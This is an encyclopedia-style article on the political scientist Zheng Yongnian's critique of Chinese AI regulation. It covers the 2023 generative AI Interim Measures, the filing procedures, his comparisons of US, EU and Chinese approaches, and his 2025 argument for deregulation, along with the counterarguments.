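# Zheng Yongnian on AI regulation in China and the risk of over-regulation

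## Zheng Yongnian and China's 2023 rules on generative AI

Zheng Yongnian (郑永年, born 1962) is a Chinese political scientist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and a widely read commentator on Chinese politics and policy. He argues that China supervises artificial intelligence too heavily for the stage its AI industry has reached. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which govern systems that produce text, images, audio or video for the Chinese public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the state internet regulator, published a draft in April 2023. That July, the CAC and six other government bodies issued a noticeably softer final text.

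Zheng studied and then taught politics at Peking University and took his doctorate at Princeton in 1995. After periods at Harvard and Nottingham, he ran the East Asian Institute at the National University of Singapore from 2008 to 2020. He moved to Shenzhen in September 2020 and became founding dean of his university's School of Public Policy four years later. His early work dealt with nationalism and with relations between Beijing and the provinces. He turned to the politics of technology well before the AI boom, publishing *Technological Empowerment*, a book on the internet, the state and society in China, in 2008.

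He writes for officials and the general public as much as for academics. He has had a column in the Singapore newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao* since 2002 and is editor-in-chief of a policy journal at South China University of Technology in Guangzhou. IPP's *公共政策研究季刊* (2025) opened one issue with a group of articles, the first by Zheng, on Chinese AI after DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model drew worldwide attention that January. Much of his writing on technology is about catching up. In *世界湾区中的粤港澳大湾区*, Zheng and He (2024) ask how the region around Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong could lead China out of a "middle technology trap", and answer that it needs basic research, ways to turn research into products, and finance. Starting from that question rather than from the dangers of AI leads to a different view of regulation.

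Journalists often describe Zheng as an adviser to Beijing. The description has some basis, since in August 2020 he was one of nine scholars who spoke at a symposium that Xi Jinping chaired on the next five-year plan. But the invitation does not show that anyone took his advice. Chinese leaders consult many academics, who disagree with one another, and Zheng works at universities rather than the agencies that draft AI rules. His essays show fairly well what a well-connected scholar can argue in public, but they are a poor guide to what the government will do next.

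### From the April draft to the Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) released its draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and took comments until 10 May, according to Zhong Lun's *要点解析丨《生成式人工智能服务管理办法(征求意见稿)》(双语)* (2023), a law firm's briefing. Some of the demands were close to impossible to meet, and Interconnected's *EU, China, US* (2023), a newsletter post, infers that regulators published them anyway to get feedback or pushback. If so, they worked through it quickly, since the preamble to the official final text, the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), dates its own approval to 23 May, thirteen days after comments closed. The rules were published on 13 July and took effect on 15 August.

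The first big change concerns who has to comply. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated the draft's Article 2 as covering the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products as well as services to the public. A lawyer could also read the looser Chinese wording as covering only those who develop or use such products to serve the public. The final Article 2 explicitly exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *平衡与发展*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, expected this to lighten the burden on model development considerably and to reassure firms that wanted generative AI only for their own staff.

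The exemption is limited for companies that plan to release a product. Article 7 gives every "provider" duties concerning its pre-training and fine-tuning data, and a provider is anyone who offers a service to the public, including through a programming interface that other firms build on. A laboratory can experiment freely, but if it plans to release the resulting model, it has to choose training data that complies with Article 7 from the start.

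Article 3, which is new, commits the state to giving equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重), to combining innovation with governance by law, and to supervision that is "inclusive and prudent" and graded by type of service. Articles 5 and 6 add promises to encourage applications, share computing power and open up public training data; the draft had only a short clause of this kind. These provisions do not release providers from any specific duty, but companies can cite them, and Article 16 requires the ministries to write graded rules that suit innovation. Cai (2023) compared the draft and final versions for Zhong Lun in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, found the final duties more restrained, and read the whole as a signal of official encouragement.

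The regulator relaxed the draft's requirements for training data. The draft made providers responsible for the legality of all their data, barred data that infringed intellectual property, and required providers to "be able to ensure" the data's truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. No company that trains on a large part of the internet can promise that. Under the final Article 7, providers must use data and base models from lawful sources, avoid infringing intellectual property, have consent or another legal basis for using personal information, and take "effective measures" to raise the data's quality rather than guarantee it.

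The final text also relaxed the duty on the accuracy of output. The draft said that generated content "shall be true and accurate", a standard that no language model met in 2023. The final text calls for effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make output more accurate and reliable. On political content, both versions invoke the "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites subversion or separatism. The final Article 4 drops the draft's vague ban on content that might disturb the economic or social order and ties the list to what existing laws already prohibit, but it adds content that harms national security and interests or damages the country's image. The regulator thus relaxed a technically unworkable requirement but kept its political controls, so whether the Interim Measures are light or heavy depends on which of these is being judged.

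Several smaller provisions changed too:

| Matter | April 2023 draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Users' identity | Providers must require real identity information (Art. 9) | Providers sign a service agreement with registered users (Art. 9) |
| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain or otherwise prevent a repeat within three months (Art. 15) | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model, report to the authorities; no fixed deadline (Art. 14) |
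| Over-reliance and addiction | Protect all users (Art. 10) | Protect minors (Art. 10) |
| Users' data | No profiling from inputs and usage (Art. 11) | No collection of unnecessary personal information; no explicit ban on profiling (Art. 11) |
| Misuse by users | Suspend or cut off users for breaches of law, business ethics or social morality (Art. 19) | Warn, restrict, suspend or cut off users for illegal activity; keep records and report it (Art. 14) |
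| Services from abroad | No provision | The CAC can have non-compliant services blocked or otherwise dealt with (Art. 20) |

Not every change in the table is a concession to industry. The duties to report to the authorities and the clause on foreign services are new. Removing the real-name clause changed little, because separate rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, already required providers to verify their users' identities.

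The penalties also changed less than they seem to have. The draft's Article 20 set a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases that no other law covered, and allowed regulators to terminate a service. The final Article 21 removes that fine and mentions suspension but not termination. But 100,000 yuan was never much of a threat to a large technology company. The larger risk comes from the statutes that both versions invoke, above all the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or five percent of a year's turnover. The Interim Measures do not change those statutes.

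Most observers at the time thought regulators had softened the rules. Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy quoted in Interconnected, called the final version "much" less strict on the day it came out. Zhang (2023), in *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand*, went further and argued that the government was trying to strengthen the industry, contrary to the popular belief that strict control was holding it back. The journal article *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* is more cautious and finds that the provisions still contain a tension between controlling risk and promoting innovation. That seems right, and companies feel the tension most in the review before release.

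### Security assessment and algorithm filing

Both versions send providers through two procedures that are older than the generative AI boom.

The security assessment requirement comes from 2018 provisions on services with "public opinion properties or social mobilisation capacity". The phrase covers forums, chat groups, public accounts, livestreams and any other service through which people can air opinions in public or act on them together. The company assesses itself or hires someone to do it. The assessment covers, among other things, whether the company verifies identities, keeps logs, can find and remove illegal content, and can assist the police. The company then submits a report to the local internet regulator and the police, who review it and may inspect the company on site.

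Algorithm filing comes from the 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what a user sees next. A company enters the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment in a CAC database. Once the documents are complete, the regulator has thirty working days to issue a filing number.

Article 6 of the draft required companies to complete both the assessment and the algorithm filing before offering any generative AI service to the public, and to submit the assessment to the CAC itself. Article 17 of the final text limits both requirements to services with public opinion properties or mobilisation capacity, and drops the word "before". This concession is much smaller in practice than on paper, because the 2018 provisions require companies to submit the assessment report before a new service goes online, and regulators treat general-purpose chatbots as falling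 within the category. Companies can lawfully delay only the algorithm filing, which is due within ten working days after launch.

Companies wait for a further filing, which covers the generative AI service as a whole and which the Interim Measures do not spell out. The company applies through the CAC's provincial office, which examines the application and passes it to the national regulator. In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document on what the company has to show. It calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a list of some 10,000 blocked keywords. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set that it ought to answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass simply by making the model avoid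 the subject.

Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. The CAC counted 302 services with a completed filing by the end of 2024. An application that calls on an already filed model needs only a lighter registration with the provincial office. Companies do complete the filing process, but these figures don't cover how long they waited or which products they never submitted.

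### The rules since 2023

Zheng does not appear to have commented publicly on either the draft or the Interim Measures in 2023. His earliest known remarks on AI regulation date from March 2024, seven months after the rules took effect. His later criticism does not show what he thought of the April draft at the time, and no evidence connects him with the softening of the text in summer 2023.

Since then, China has added to the rules he has criticised. In March 2025 the CAC and three other agencies issued labelling measures that build on a brief clause in the Interim Measures and took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must put a visible or audible notice on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users when a post is, or may be, AI-generated. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in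 January 2026 with an article on AI that provides for support for research and computing infrastructure, as well as ethical norms and risk monitoring.

Narrower rules followed. On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued provisional measures on "anthropomorphic" services, meaning AI companions that offer sustained emotional interaction. A University of Cologne blog describes them as the first national regulation anywhere devoted to such services, and notes that they treat emotional dependence as a separate category of risk. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) reported that by September an official of the China Internet Network Information Center put the number of AI-related regulations since June 2025 at around 20. The same official pointed to guidelines from the education, commerce and health authorities on how to bring AI into their sectors,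 so the figure does not amount to 20 new restrictions. According to the centre's report, China had more than 700 million generative AI users, 98 million more than six months earlier.

China still has no comprehensive AI statute. The State Council, China's cabinet, put an AI Law on its legislative plan in June 2023 (Global Times, 2023) and listed it again in 2024. The 2025 plan dropped the bill and kept only a general commitment to legislate for the healthy development of AI. China therefore still regulates AI through measures like those of 2023, which ministries can write and revise far more quickly than the legislature can pass a law.

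Interest in legislation revived in 2026. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), published in July, reported that China intended to speed up its AI legislation and presented the views of two legal scholars, Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin. They favour rules for particular sectors first and a national AI law "once the necessary conditions are in place". For now they would give priority to removing institutional barriers to AI development and filling gaps on data, intellectual property and liability, which is close to what an advocate of lighter regulation would want. But they would also improve algorithm registration and security assessment and, when the time is right, move both from administrative rules into higher-level legislation, which would give them more authority and make them harder to undo. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for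 the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

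## How Zheng compares the United States, the European Union and China

Zheng's criticism of Chinese AI regulation grew out of a comparison between countries, which he made twice in the spring of 2024. He first made it on 24 March at the China Development Forum, an annual meeting in Beijing where senior officials talk to the heads of foreign companies. The China Development Research Foundation, which ran the event, paraphrased his remarks in two short paragraphs of *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024), its summary of a session on AI governance. The labels in the summary are probably Zheng's own, but the foundation may have written the sentences around them.

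### Four models

In this scheme, the United States is development-led (发展导向). It has few rules, and generative and commercial AI have done very well there. The EU is rule-led (规制导向), and its strength is using its huge market to set rules for the rest of the world. Singapore and Vietnam represent other Asian countries that use AI to serve economic growth, under what Zheng called nationwide openness with effective management. China is mainly supervision-led (监管导向) and has done well in face recognition, image processing and personal information.

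Much of this comparison was familiar. Joseph Sifakis, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist on the same panel, also contrasted strict European law with American guidance that suits the big technology companies. Zheng added a separate category for China, which depends on a distinction that is not apparent in English.

Translators use "regulation" for both 规制 (*guizhi*) and 监管 (*jianguan*). 规制 combines characters for rules and restraint, while 监管 combines characters for watching and managing. In *規制的經濟法屬性及構成要素*, an article on economic law, Xue (2022) argues that 规制 originates in law and is the joint work of the legislature, executive and courts, while agencies that regulate under such a law are only enforcing it. On this reading, a rule-led system sets most obligations in a statute beforehand, while a supervision-led system leaves more to an agency that reviews products, inspects companies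 and orders corrections.

Chinese writers do not always distinguish 规制 from 监管 as Zheng does. Zhang Qing's overview *规制的种类和发展趋势* (2015) gives "government 监管" as another name for 规制 and treats both as translations of "regulation". Zheng's contrast is therefore his own emphasis, not a standard definition. It still reflects a real difference. The European Parliament and the member states passed the EU's AI Act as a statute, whereas the CAC drafted the Interim Measures and also reviews the services they cover.

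Zheng's Chinese examples suggest that "supervision-led" may partly describe what Chinese companies built AI for, as well as how the state oversees them, since police forces and local governments are major buyers of face recognition.

### Engine and brakes

Around the end of May 2024, Zheng gave a longer interview to the Institute of Public Policy at South China University of Technology, where he edits a journal. This time he left out the Asian group and compared only America, China and Europe. In the English text, Geopolitechs' *Zheng Yongnian*, he compares technology to a car, which needs both an engine and brakes. He said America's engine was running at high speed partly because it had no brakes. Washington had "virtually no federal regulatory framework" and left legislation to the states. China, he said, had built good brakes and now had to work on its engine.

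He also called American AI a spear, built for attack, and Chinese AI a shield. He saw the two countries' strengths as complementary, with America ahead in large models and algorithms and China ahead in regulation and applications of big data. He thought America "especially" should learn from China's regulatory measures. He pointed to the harm that unregulated AI was already doing in the United States through fake news, leaks of private data, and calls in a fake Biden voice that urged people not to vote in a primary. He added that American companies were citing competition from China to lobby against regulation.

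Zheng was right that the United States had no general AI statute, but it did have some limits on AI. The fake calls in New Hampshire in January 2024 are a weaker example than they seem, because within weeks the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing law on automated calls covered AI-generated voices. It later fined the consultant responsible $6 million. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, still in force when Zheng spoke, also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

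It is also hard to see how the two countries would exchange their strengths. Companies can copy each other's algorithms and business ideas fairly easily, but the United States could not simply adopt Chinese supervision, because much of it polices political speech that the American constitution protects. Labels on synthetic media would be easier to adopt, but Zheng named no particular Chinese rule that the United States should copy.

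In 2024, Zheng advised China to build a stronger engine (AI development) but did not ask for weaker brakes (regulation). He openly called for looser rules only in 2025. The metaphor makes development and regulation easy to separate, because a car's brakes hardly affect the engine until the driver presses them, but a filing requirement takes up a company's time at every launch.

China Daily's *Seeking common ground for meaningful Sino-US dialogue* (2024), a set of English-language excerpts from the interview, kept Zheng's advice that America should learn from Chinese regulation. It left out the passage on China's need to learn from America, his remarks about cars and his criticism of Europe.

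### Why AI talks should not become nuclear talks

The title of the Geopolitechs text comes from Zheng's hope that Chinese-American dialogue on AI would not become a new "nuclear weapons negotiation". He took the comparison from Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, and partly agreed with it. Kissinger thought that climate change, public health and non-proliferation were no longer enough to get the two governments to negotiate, but that AI might be, because it threatened everyone.

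Zheng worried about the kind of relationship such talks produce. Washington and Moscow negotiated because each could destroy the other, and the result was a "cold peace". Nuclear weapons mostly deter, and ordinary people never touch them, whereas people use AI every day. If both governments treated AI purely as a tool of strategic competition, they would lose much of its everyday benefit. He also thought restriction would not work well, because the technology spreads easily and neither country can completely shut out the other's AI. He complained that Washington put restricting China's AI first.

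Su and Jia (2025) criticize the nuclear analogy in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, published in a Peking University journal. They agree with Zheng that people who stress what AI and nuclear technology have in common overlook differences in how the two work and do harm. But they warn against thinking about AI through the American-Soviet Cold War, since this leaves out every other country. Zheng's own picture of two complementary powers is open to the same objection.

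He also gives arms control too little credit. American and Soviet negotiators agreed on limits they could check and on emergency lines of communication without admiring each other's systems. The talks Zheng welcomed achieved less. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but produced no concrete decisions or joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). The clearest result of this diplomacy came that November, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

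Official AI talks then stopped for two years. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new dialogue. The American treasury secretary counted planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's main achievements, according to the newsletter report *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, Xiao (2026) wants the dialogue to manage shared risks and keep competition from causing a crisis, but does not expect it to end the rivalry. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both sides in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* to discuss the pace of frontier development. These aims are closer to arms control than to the mutual learning Zheng hoped for.

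### The case against the EU AI Act

Zheng treated his third model, the EU, mainly as a warning. Its member states had just given the AI Act their final approval when he spoke. He objected that the act sorts AI by its supposed risk to society and backs strict duties with penalties heavy enough to deter companies. He expected it to hinder innovation, "especially in the field of generative AI". He also thought Europe's dense rules, including those on data, had already slowed it down, so that although it led in rule-making, it trailed the United States, and in many respects even China, in developing the technology.

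The Act does sort AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or act as safety components in machinery. It mostly requires transparency for chatbots and image generators, and it places no duties on systems with little risk. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. Fines can reach €35 million or seven percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for banned practices, and €15 million or three percent for most other breaches.

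Those are large sums, but the maximum fines under China's Personal Information Protection Law are of the same order. Generative AI is also a poor example of European strictness, because a company can release an ordinary chatbot in the EU without prior official review, which it cannot do in China.

The Act also cannot have caused the lag Zheng described. The EU published it on 12 July 2024, after the interview, and the first bans applied in February 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service has since updated. Companies may have held back in anticipation, since the Commission had proposed the law in 2021, but American firms dominated the internet long before that.

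Europe's data rules are a better candidate, because the General Data Protection Regulation has applied since May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022) estimated that the regulation drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the rate at which new ones entered. The study covers phone apps, not AI models, but it is evidence that strict data rules can reduce the number of new products.

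Other explanations probably matter more than regulation. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness put the EU's share of global venture capital fundraising at 5 percent, compared with 52 percent for the United States and 40 percent for China. Draghi also blamed regulation, which partly supports Zheng. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, instead emphasizes shallow capital markets, a fragmented market, harsh bankruptcy laws and a failure to attract foreign talent. Even if the EU repealed the AI Act, a start-up expanding across Europe would still have to deal with many languages and national legal systems.

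China complicates Zheng's argument. Its rules are strict too, yet by his own account it had overtaken Europe in many respects. A large home market and plentiful capital seem to have outweighed the rules. The comparison is inexact, though, because China enforces its rules unevenly. Emmie Hine, a technology law researcher writing for the transatlantic think tank CEPA, describes China's AI rules as reactive and patchily enforced, a "hammer" that the Communist Party keeps for future threats to stability.

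Some scholars reply that clear rules can help companies. In *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, a comparison of AI governance from Peking University's law school, Ling and Ma (2025) accept that European developers face high compliance costs but think these developers may gain from clear rules and public funding. They also suggest that a company may find it easier to learn where the red lines are and move fast within them in China than under America's scattered laws. Hine is more guarded, arguing that regulation neither necessarily stifles innovation nor automatically creates it, and that small firms cannot hire hundreds of compliance staff.

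This reply holds only if the rules are clear, and Europe has struggled to make them so. Companies that follow official technical standards are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline for the high-risk standards and a second deadline that August, and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline. A firm could therefore know that it faced strict duties without knowing how to meet them. This is a good argument against how the EU has carried out the Act, which is somewhat different from Zheng's complaint that the rules are too strict.

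### The labels in late 2026

The EU has since retreated a little. An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the high-risk duties, which now come last in the timetable:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on unacceptable practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models |
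| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties and most other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added by the Omnibus |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The Omnibus also eases some duties for smaller companies (CADE, *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*). But "rule-led" still fits Europe well, because the EU has kept the Act's main provisions and risk tiers and added a ban on apps that make fake nude images. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presents keeping the provisions and tiers as a strength. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Raposo agrees with Zheng that the Act over-regulates and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

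"Development-led" describes the White House's approach to AI better than that of the United States as a whole. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 and told agencies to remove obstacles to AI. Ling and Ma saw little change in the underlying rules and describe the American system as soft at the federal level and hard in the states. California, for example, has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026.

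The federal government has tried to override state AI laws, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) shows that the dispute was still going on in late November. A bipartisan House draft in June would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. It would also have required audits of the leading laboratories twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Such audits would be a federal restraint of the kind Zheng found missing. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible.

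The Asian group is now the least accurate part of Zheng's comparison. Vietnam passed a comprehensive AI law with risk tiers in December 2025, moving it towards the European model, while Singapore still relies largely on voluntary frameworks.

"Supervision-led" is still accurate for China in that the CAC and other agencies hold the power, but it leaves out too much of the overall approach. Ling and Ma prefer "companion-style" regulation (伴侣型监管), in which the state funds and promotes companies while watching them closely, and they put Britain in the same group. They also note that Beijing sometimes tolerates loose enforcement while a technology is young and tightens it later, as when some cities allowed driverless taxi trials before formal rules existed.

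A Chinese report from September 2026 reverses Zheng's order, in which regulation came before development. As China Daily summarised it, the country's approach to generative AI was moving from a focus "solely on technological development" to one that also stressed application and comprehensive regulation. That can't be quite right, given the 2023 rules, but it suggests that not everyone in China thinks regulation came first. Chinese AI has in any case continued to grow under regulation. Chen and Gu (2026), in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article in the state-run Global Times, report that the Chinese model Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is the largest open-source model in the world, though size is a crude measure of ability.

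## The argument that China regulates AI too much

Zheng first called openly for looser AI rules in a post in February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model. The Korea Times' *China is right to celebrate DeepSeek success but AI race isn't over* summarises the post. Zheng thought DeepSeek deserved its praise in state media but worried that the praise was feeding a harmful nationalism. He wrote that America still led in chips and data quality, and that China was losing AI talent to America because of over-regulation (监管过度). He thought China should "moderately relax regulation, if not completely 'deregulate' like the U.S."

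In March he widened the case in an interview with the South China Morning Post, which IPP (2025) published in Chinese. Together the two texts give an argument with four premises:

1. China supervises AI heavily although its industry is still catching up.
2. Heavy supervision drives talented people and companies abroad.
3. America is loosening its own rules, so strict rules now cost China more than they used to.
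4. A great power loses through failures in its own development, and its rivals matter much less.

Zheng concludes that China should loosen its rules but keep red lines on environmental protection, labour rights and ESG (environmental, social and governance standards for companies). He would also make open source a national policy and connect data that internet restrictions now keep separate.

These are odd red lines for AI, since the Interim Measures cover neither pollution nor working conditions. In the interview, Zheng named no AI rule he would drop. He was defending private business in general. He listed biomedicine and the internet alongside AI, and suggested that looser rules could create a Chinese market for private boats. He also backed Elon Musk's cuts to the American bureaucracy, which goes further than "moderately" suggests.

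### How heavy the rules are

In the same issue of IPP's journal, Jia Kai, a public policy scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and three colleagues also argue that China regulates AI too much. They thank Zheng for his guidance, but the claims are their own, and they finished most of the paper in December 2024, before R1 came out. They describe a habit of putting supervision first (重监管): officials issue rules before an industry has developed, write them too loosely to apply, and then have to bend or ignore them. By their count, ministries and local governments issued nearly 30 regulatory measures in the last four months of 2023, on subjects from national security to copyright. Chinese developers were still following foreign models at the time, and the paper treats the harms these measures addressed as largely imaginary. It calls for vigorous deregulation, which goes further than Zheng's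 proposals.

Jia and colleagues cite no source for the count and do not list the measures, so readers can't tell how many put real duties on companies. Some local AI rules from these years mainly promoted the industry.

Angela Zhang, the law professor who in 2023 saw the Interim Measures as help for the industry, takes the opposite view of the same period in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. She accepts that China was the only country to require something like a licence before a company launched a generative AI service. But she thinks the Interim Measures and local AI laws do little to protect the public, and mainly signal to companies and officials that the leadership wants AI to grow. The state has little reason to be strict with AI companies because it invests in them, supplies them with data and buys their products. A weak economy and American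 chip restrictions further reduced its incentive to be strict. Zhang expects this leniency to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage, at the risk that regulators fall behind the technology and accidents follow.

Zhang agrees with Jia and colleagues that vague Chinese rules can matter for the message companies take from them as well as for their enforcement, but she thinks the message is encouraging. Jia and colleagues think the stern wording frightens companies, and they say fear of sudden intervention is one reason so many Chinese AI firms are keen to expand overseas. Companies' behavior in China fits Zhang's view better. Jia and colleagues themselves complain that Chinese developers released 238 large language models between October 2023 and September 2024, many of them nearly identical, which a frightened industry would be unlikely to do.

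Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argue that China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel weak. The leaders cracked down on technology companies from 2020 to late 2022, then relaxed after ChatGPT showed how far behind China was. Carnegie points out that companies filed 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024. But the Interim Measures took effect only in mid-August 2023, so the monthly rate rose less sharply, from about 14 services in 2023 to about 20 in 2024.

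If Carnegie is right about the cycle, in which China's leaders loosen AI regulation when they feel behind, Zheng's gloomy tone after DeepSeek's success makes good tactical sense. Leaders are more likely to loosen regulation if he persuades them that China is still behind.

The premise that China supervises AI heavily is about half true. It holds for political content and public product launches, but much less for research, where the 2023 rules leave companies largely alone. Zheng's argument is stronger for the crackdown of 2020–22. He traces the loss of foreign confidence to official action against property, internet and tutoring companies, and Zhang agrees that erratic policy in those years scared off investors. But those were sudden campaigns. Companies that fear another one need predictable rules, which cutting the number of AI duties would not provide.

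### Who leaves, and why

Jia and colleagues also report on 2,800 Chinese AI specialists who took part in NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, over the past ten years. They say about 75 percent now work outside China, including around 1,700 in the United States, but they don't name a source for these figures either.

Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence that AI regulation drove people to leave. The ten-year period began in about 2014, but China's first rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. Many of these people must have left well before China regulated AI. NeurIPS also usually meets in North America, so a count of participants over-represents researchers who already live there.

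Zheng was already worried about talent before the rules existed. In a December 2022 speech, translated in Pekingnology's *Zheng Yongnian on Openness, Market of ideas, and Scientific Innovation*, he said that most talented Chinese people who had studied in America had stayed there. He proposed openness, meaning more exchange with the West and competition for talent from around the world. By 2025 he still saw the same problem, but mainly blamed regulation.

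The trend has also been moving in China's favor. MacroPolo, an American think tank that tracked researchers who published at NeurIPS, found that the share of top-tier AI researchers working in China rose from 11 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2022, a period that includes most of the crackdown. According to the Hoover Institution, more than half of DeepSeek's researchers trained entirely in China, and most of those who had been at elite American institutions returned. This shows that China can staff a leading laboratory without the people who left for good. But a study of one Chinese company's staff will miss most of those people, so it can't show that the losses are small.

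The state has meanwhile tried other ways to keep researchers. After DeepSeek released R1, according to the Carnegie Endowment, officials in Zhejiang province reportedly began to screen the company's investors and told headhunters not to approach its staff, and some employees handed in their passports. These actions support Zheng's fear of heavy-handed government better than anything in the Interim Measures does. They may keep current researchers in Hangzhou, but they give Chinese doctoral students in California a reason not to return.

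Zheng's example of the effect on companies is the games industry. He said strict supervision had made it hard for many firms in Shenzhen, Guangzhou and the Yangtze delta to survive, and that some had moved abroad, to Indonesia for instance. He did not name any of the firms, and the rules involved are not AI rules. Game studios need a state licence for each title, and the authorities stopped issuing licences for about eight months from July 2021. The comparison is still relevant because a public chatbot in China also needs official clearance. An AI example came later in 2025, when Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore. American limits on investment in Chinese AI also gave it a reason to move, so this case doesn't isolate the effect of Chinese rules.

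### The pull of America

Zheng is right that the harm a rule does depends partly on what competitors do. A founder who would tolerate slow approval at home may leave if another country requires no approval. But Washington had few AI rules to remove, and visas probably matter more to a Chinese founder or engineer. Zheng himself says first- or second-generation immigrants founded more than two-thirds of Silicon Valley's unicorns (private start-ups worth over $1 billion). In September 2025, while deregulating American companies, the Trump administration made it harder for foreigners to join them by putting a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main route for foreign engineers.

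Zheng's most general argument is that countries defeat themselves rather than each other, which he told the South China Morning Post is fundamentally a problem of development. He thinks the Soviet Union collapsed because it failed to reform and develop its economy, and that America was only part of the background. In the 2022 speech, he gave a slightly different explanation, saying that the Soviet Union lost because it closed itself off from foreign ideas and markets.

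Historians could dispute either version. Even if Zheng is right, it follows that China should look after its own development, but not that regulation is holding it back. The same premise would equally support the case for more basic research or a better venture capital system, and Zheng has argued for both.

### DeepSeek and the Hangzhou start-ups

Zheng told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek showed the importance of deregulation. DeepSeek is one of Hangzhou's "six little dragons", a group of young technology companies that also includes the robot maker Unitree. He said the companies succeeded precisely because the government did not interfere.

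He had said something rather different a month earlier in an interview with Xiakedao, a People's Daily commentary account. He praised Hangzhou for building infrastructure on a scale no private company could manage. He also credited the industry around Zhejiang University and the province's large middle class, which he thought was willing to make risky long-term investments. He said China walks on two legs, government and market, and that many promising young companies still needed state resources.

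The two accounts are compatible if "interference" means telling companies what to make. Hangzhou is then an example of a government that provides infrastructure and leaves product decisions to companies. That is a sensible lesson, but it has little to do with whether the CAC should review chatbots.

DeepSeek also launched V3 and R1 more than a year after the 2023 Interim Measures took effect. A critic of Zheng could object that rules which allowed a world-class model can't be very heavy. A defender could reply that the Measures exempt research that does not reach the public, so DeepSeek did its most important work where the rules were lightest. DeepSeek was also connected to a hedge fund, High-Flyer, so it had less need of the investors whom the crackdown had scared away. This is a good reply, but it makes DeepSeek an argument for an exemption that China already has. One company's success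 is also not evidence about the start-ups that gave up.

Zheng gave DeepSeek's R1 measured praise, calling it a "milestone" improvement that followed the same direction as American models by a different route. In Sinification's *Sinicising AI*, he says more bluntly that DeepSeek is a success but produces knowledge no differently from ChatGPT.

### Open source and isolated data

Zheng most admired DeepSeek for publishing its work. He told Xiakedao that R1 was a victory for open source, and that every technology has small faults, however clever its makers, which are more likely to be found when more people look. In the February post he complained that many Chinese companies had built on Western open source and then closed their own products, which he said would leave them behind in the long run. R1 is more precisely called open-weight, because anyone can download the trained model but DeepSeek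 did not publish the data behind it.

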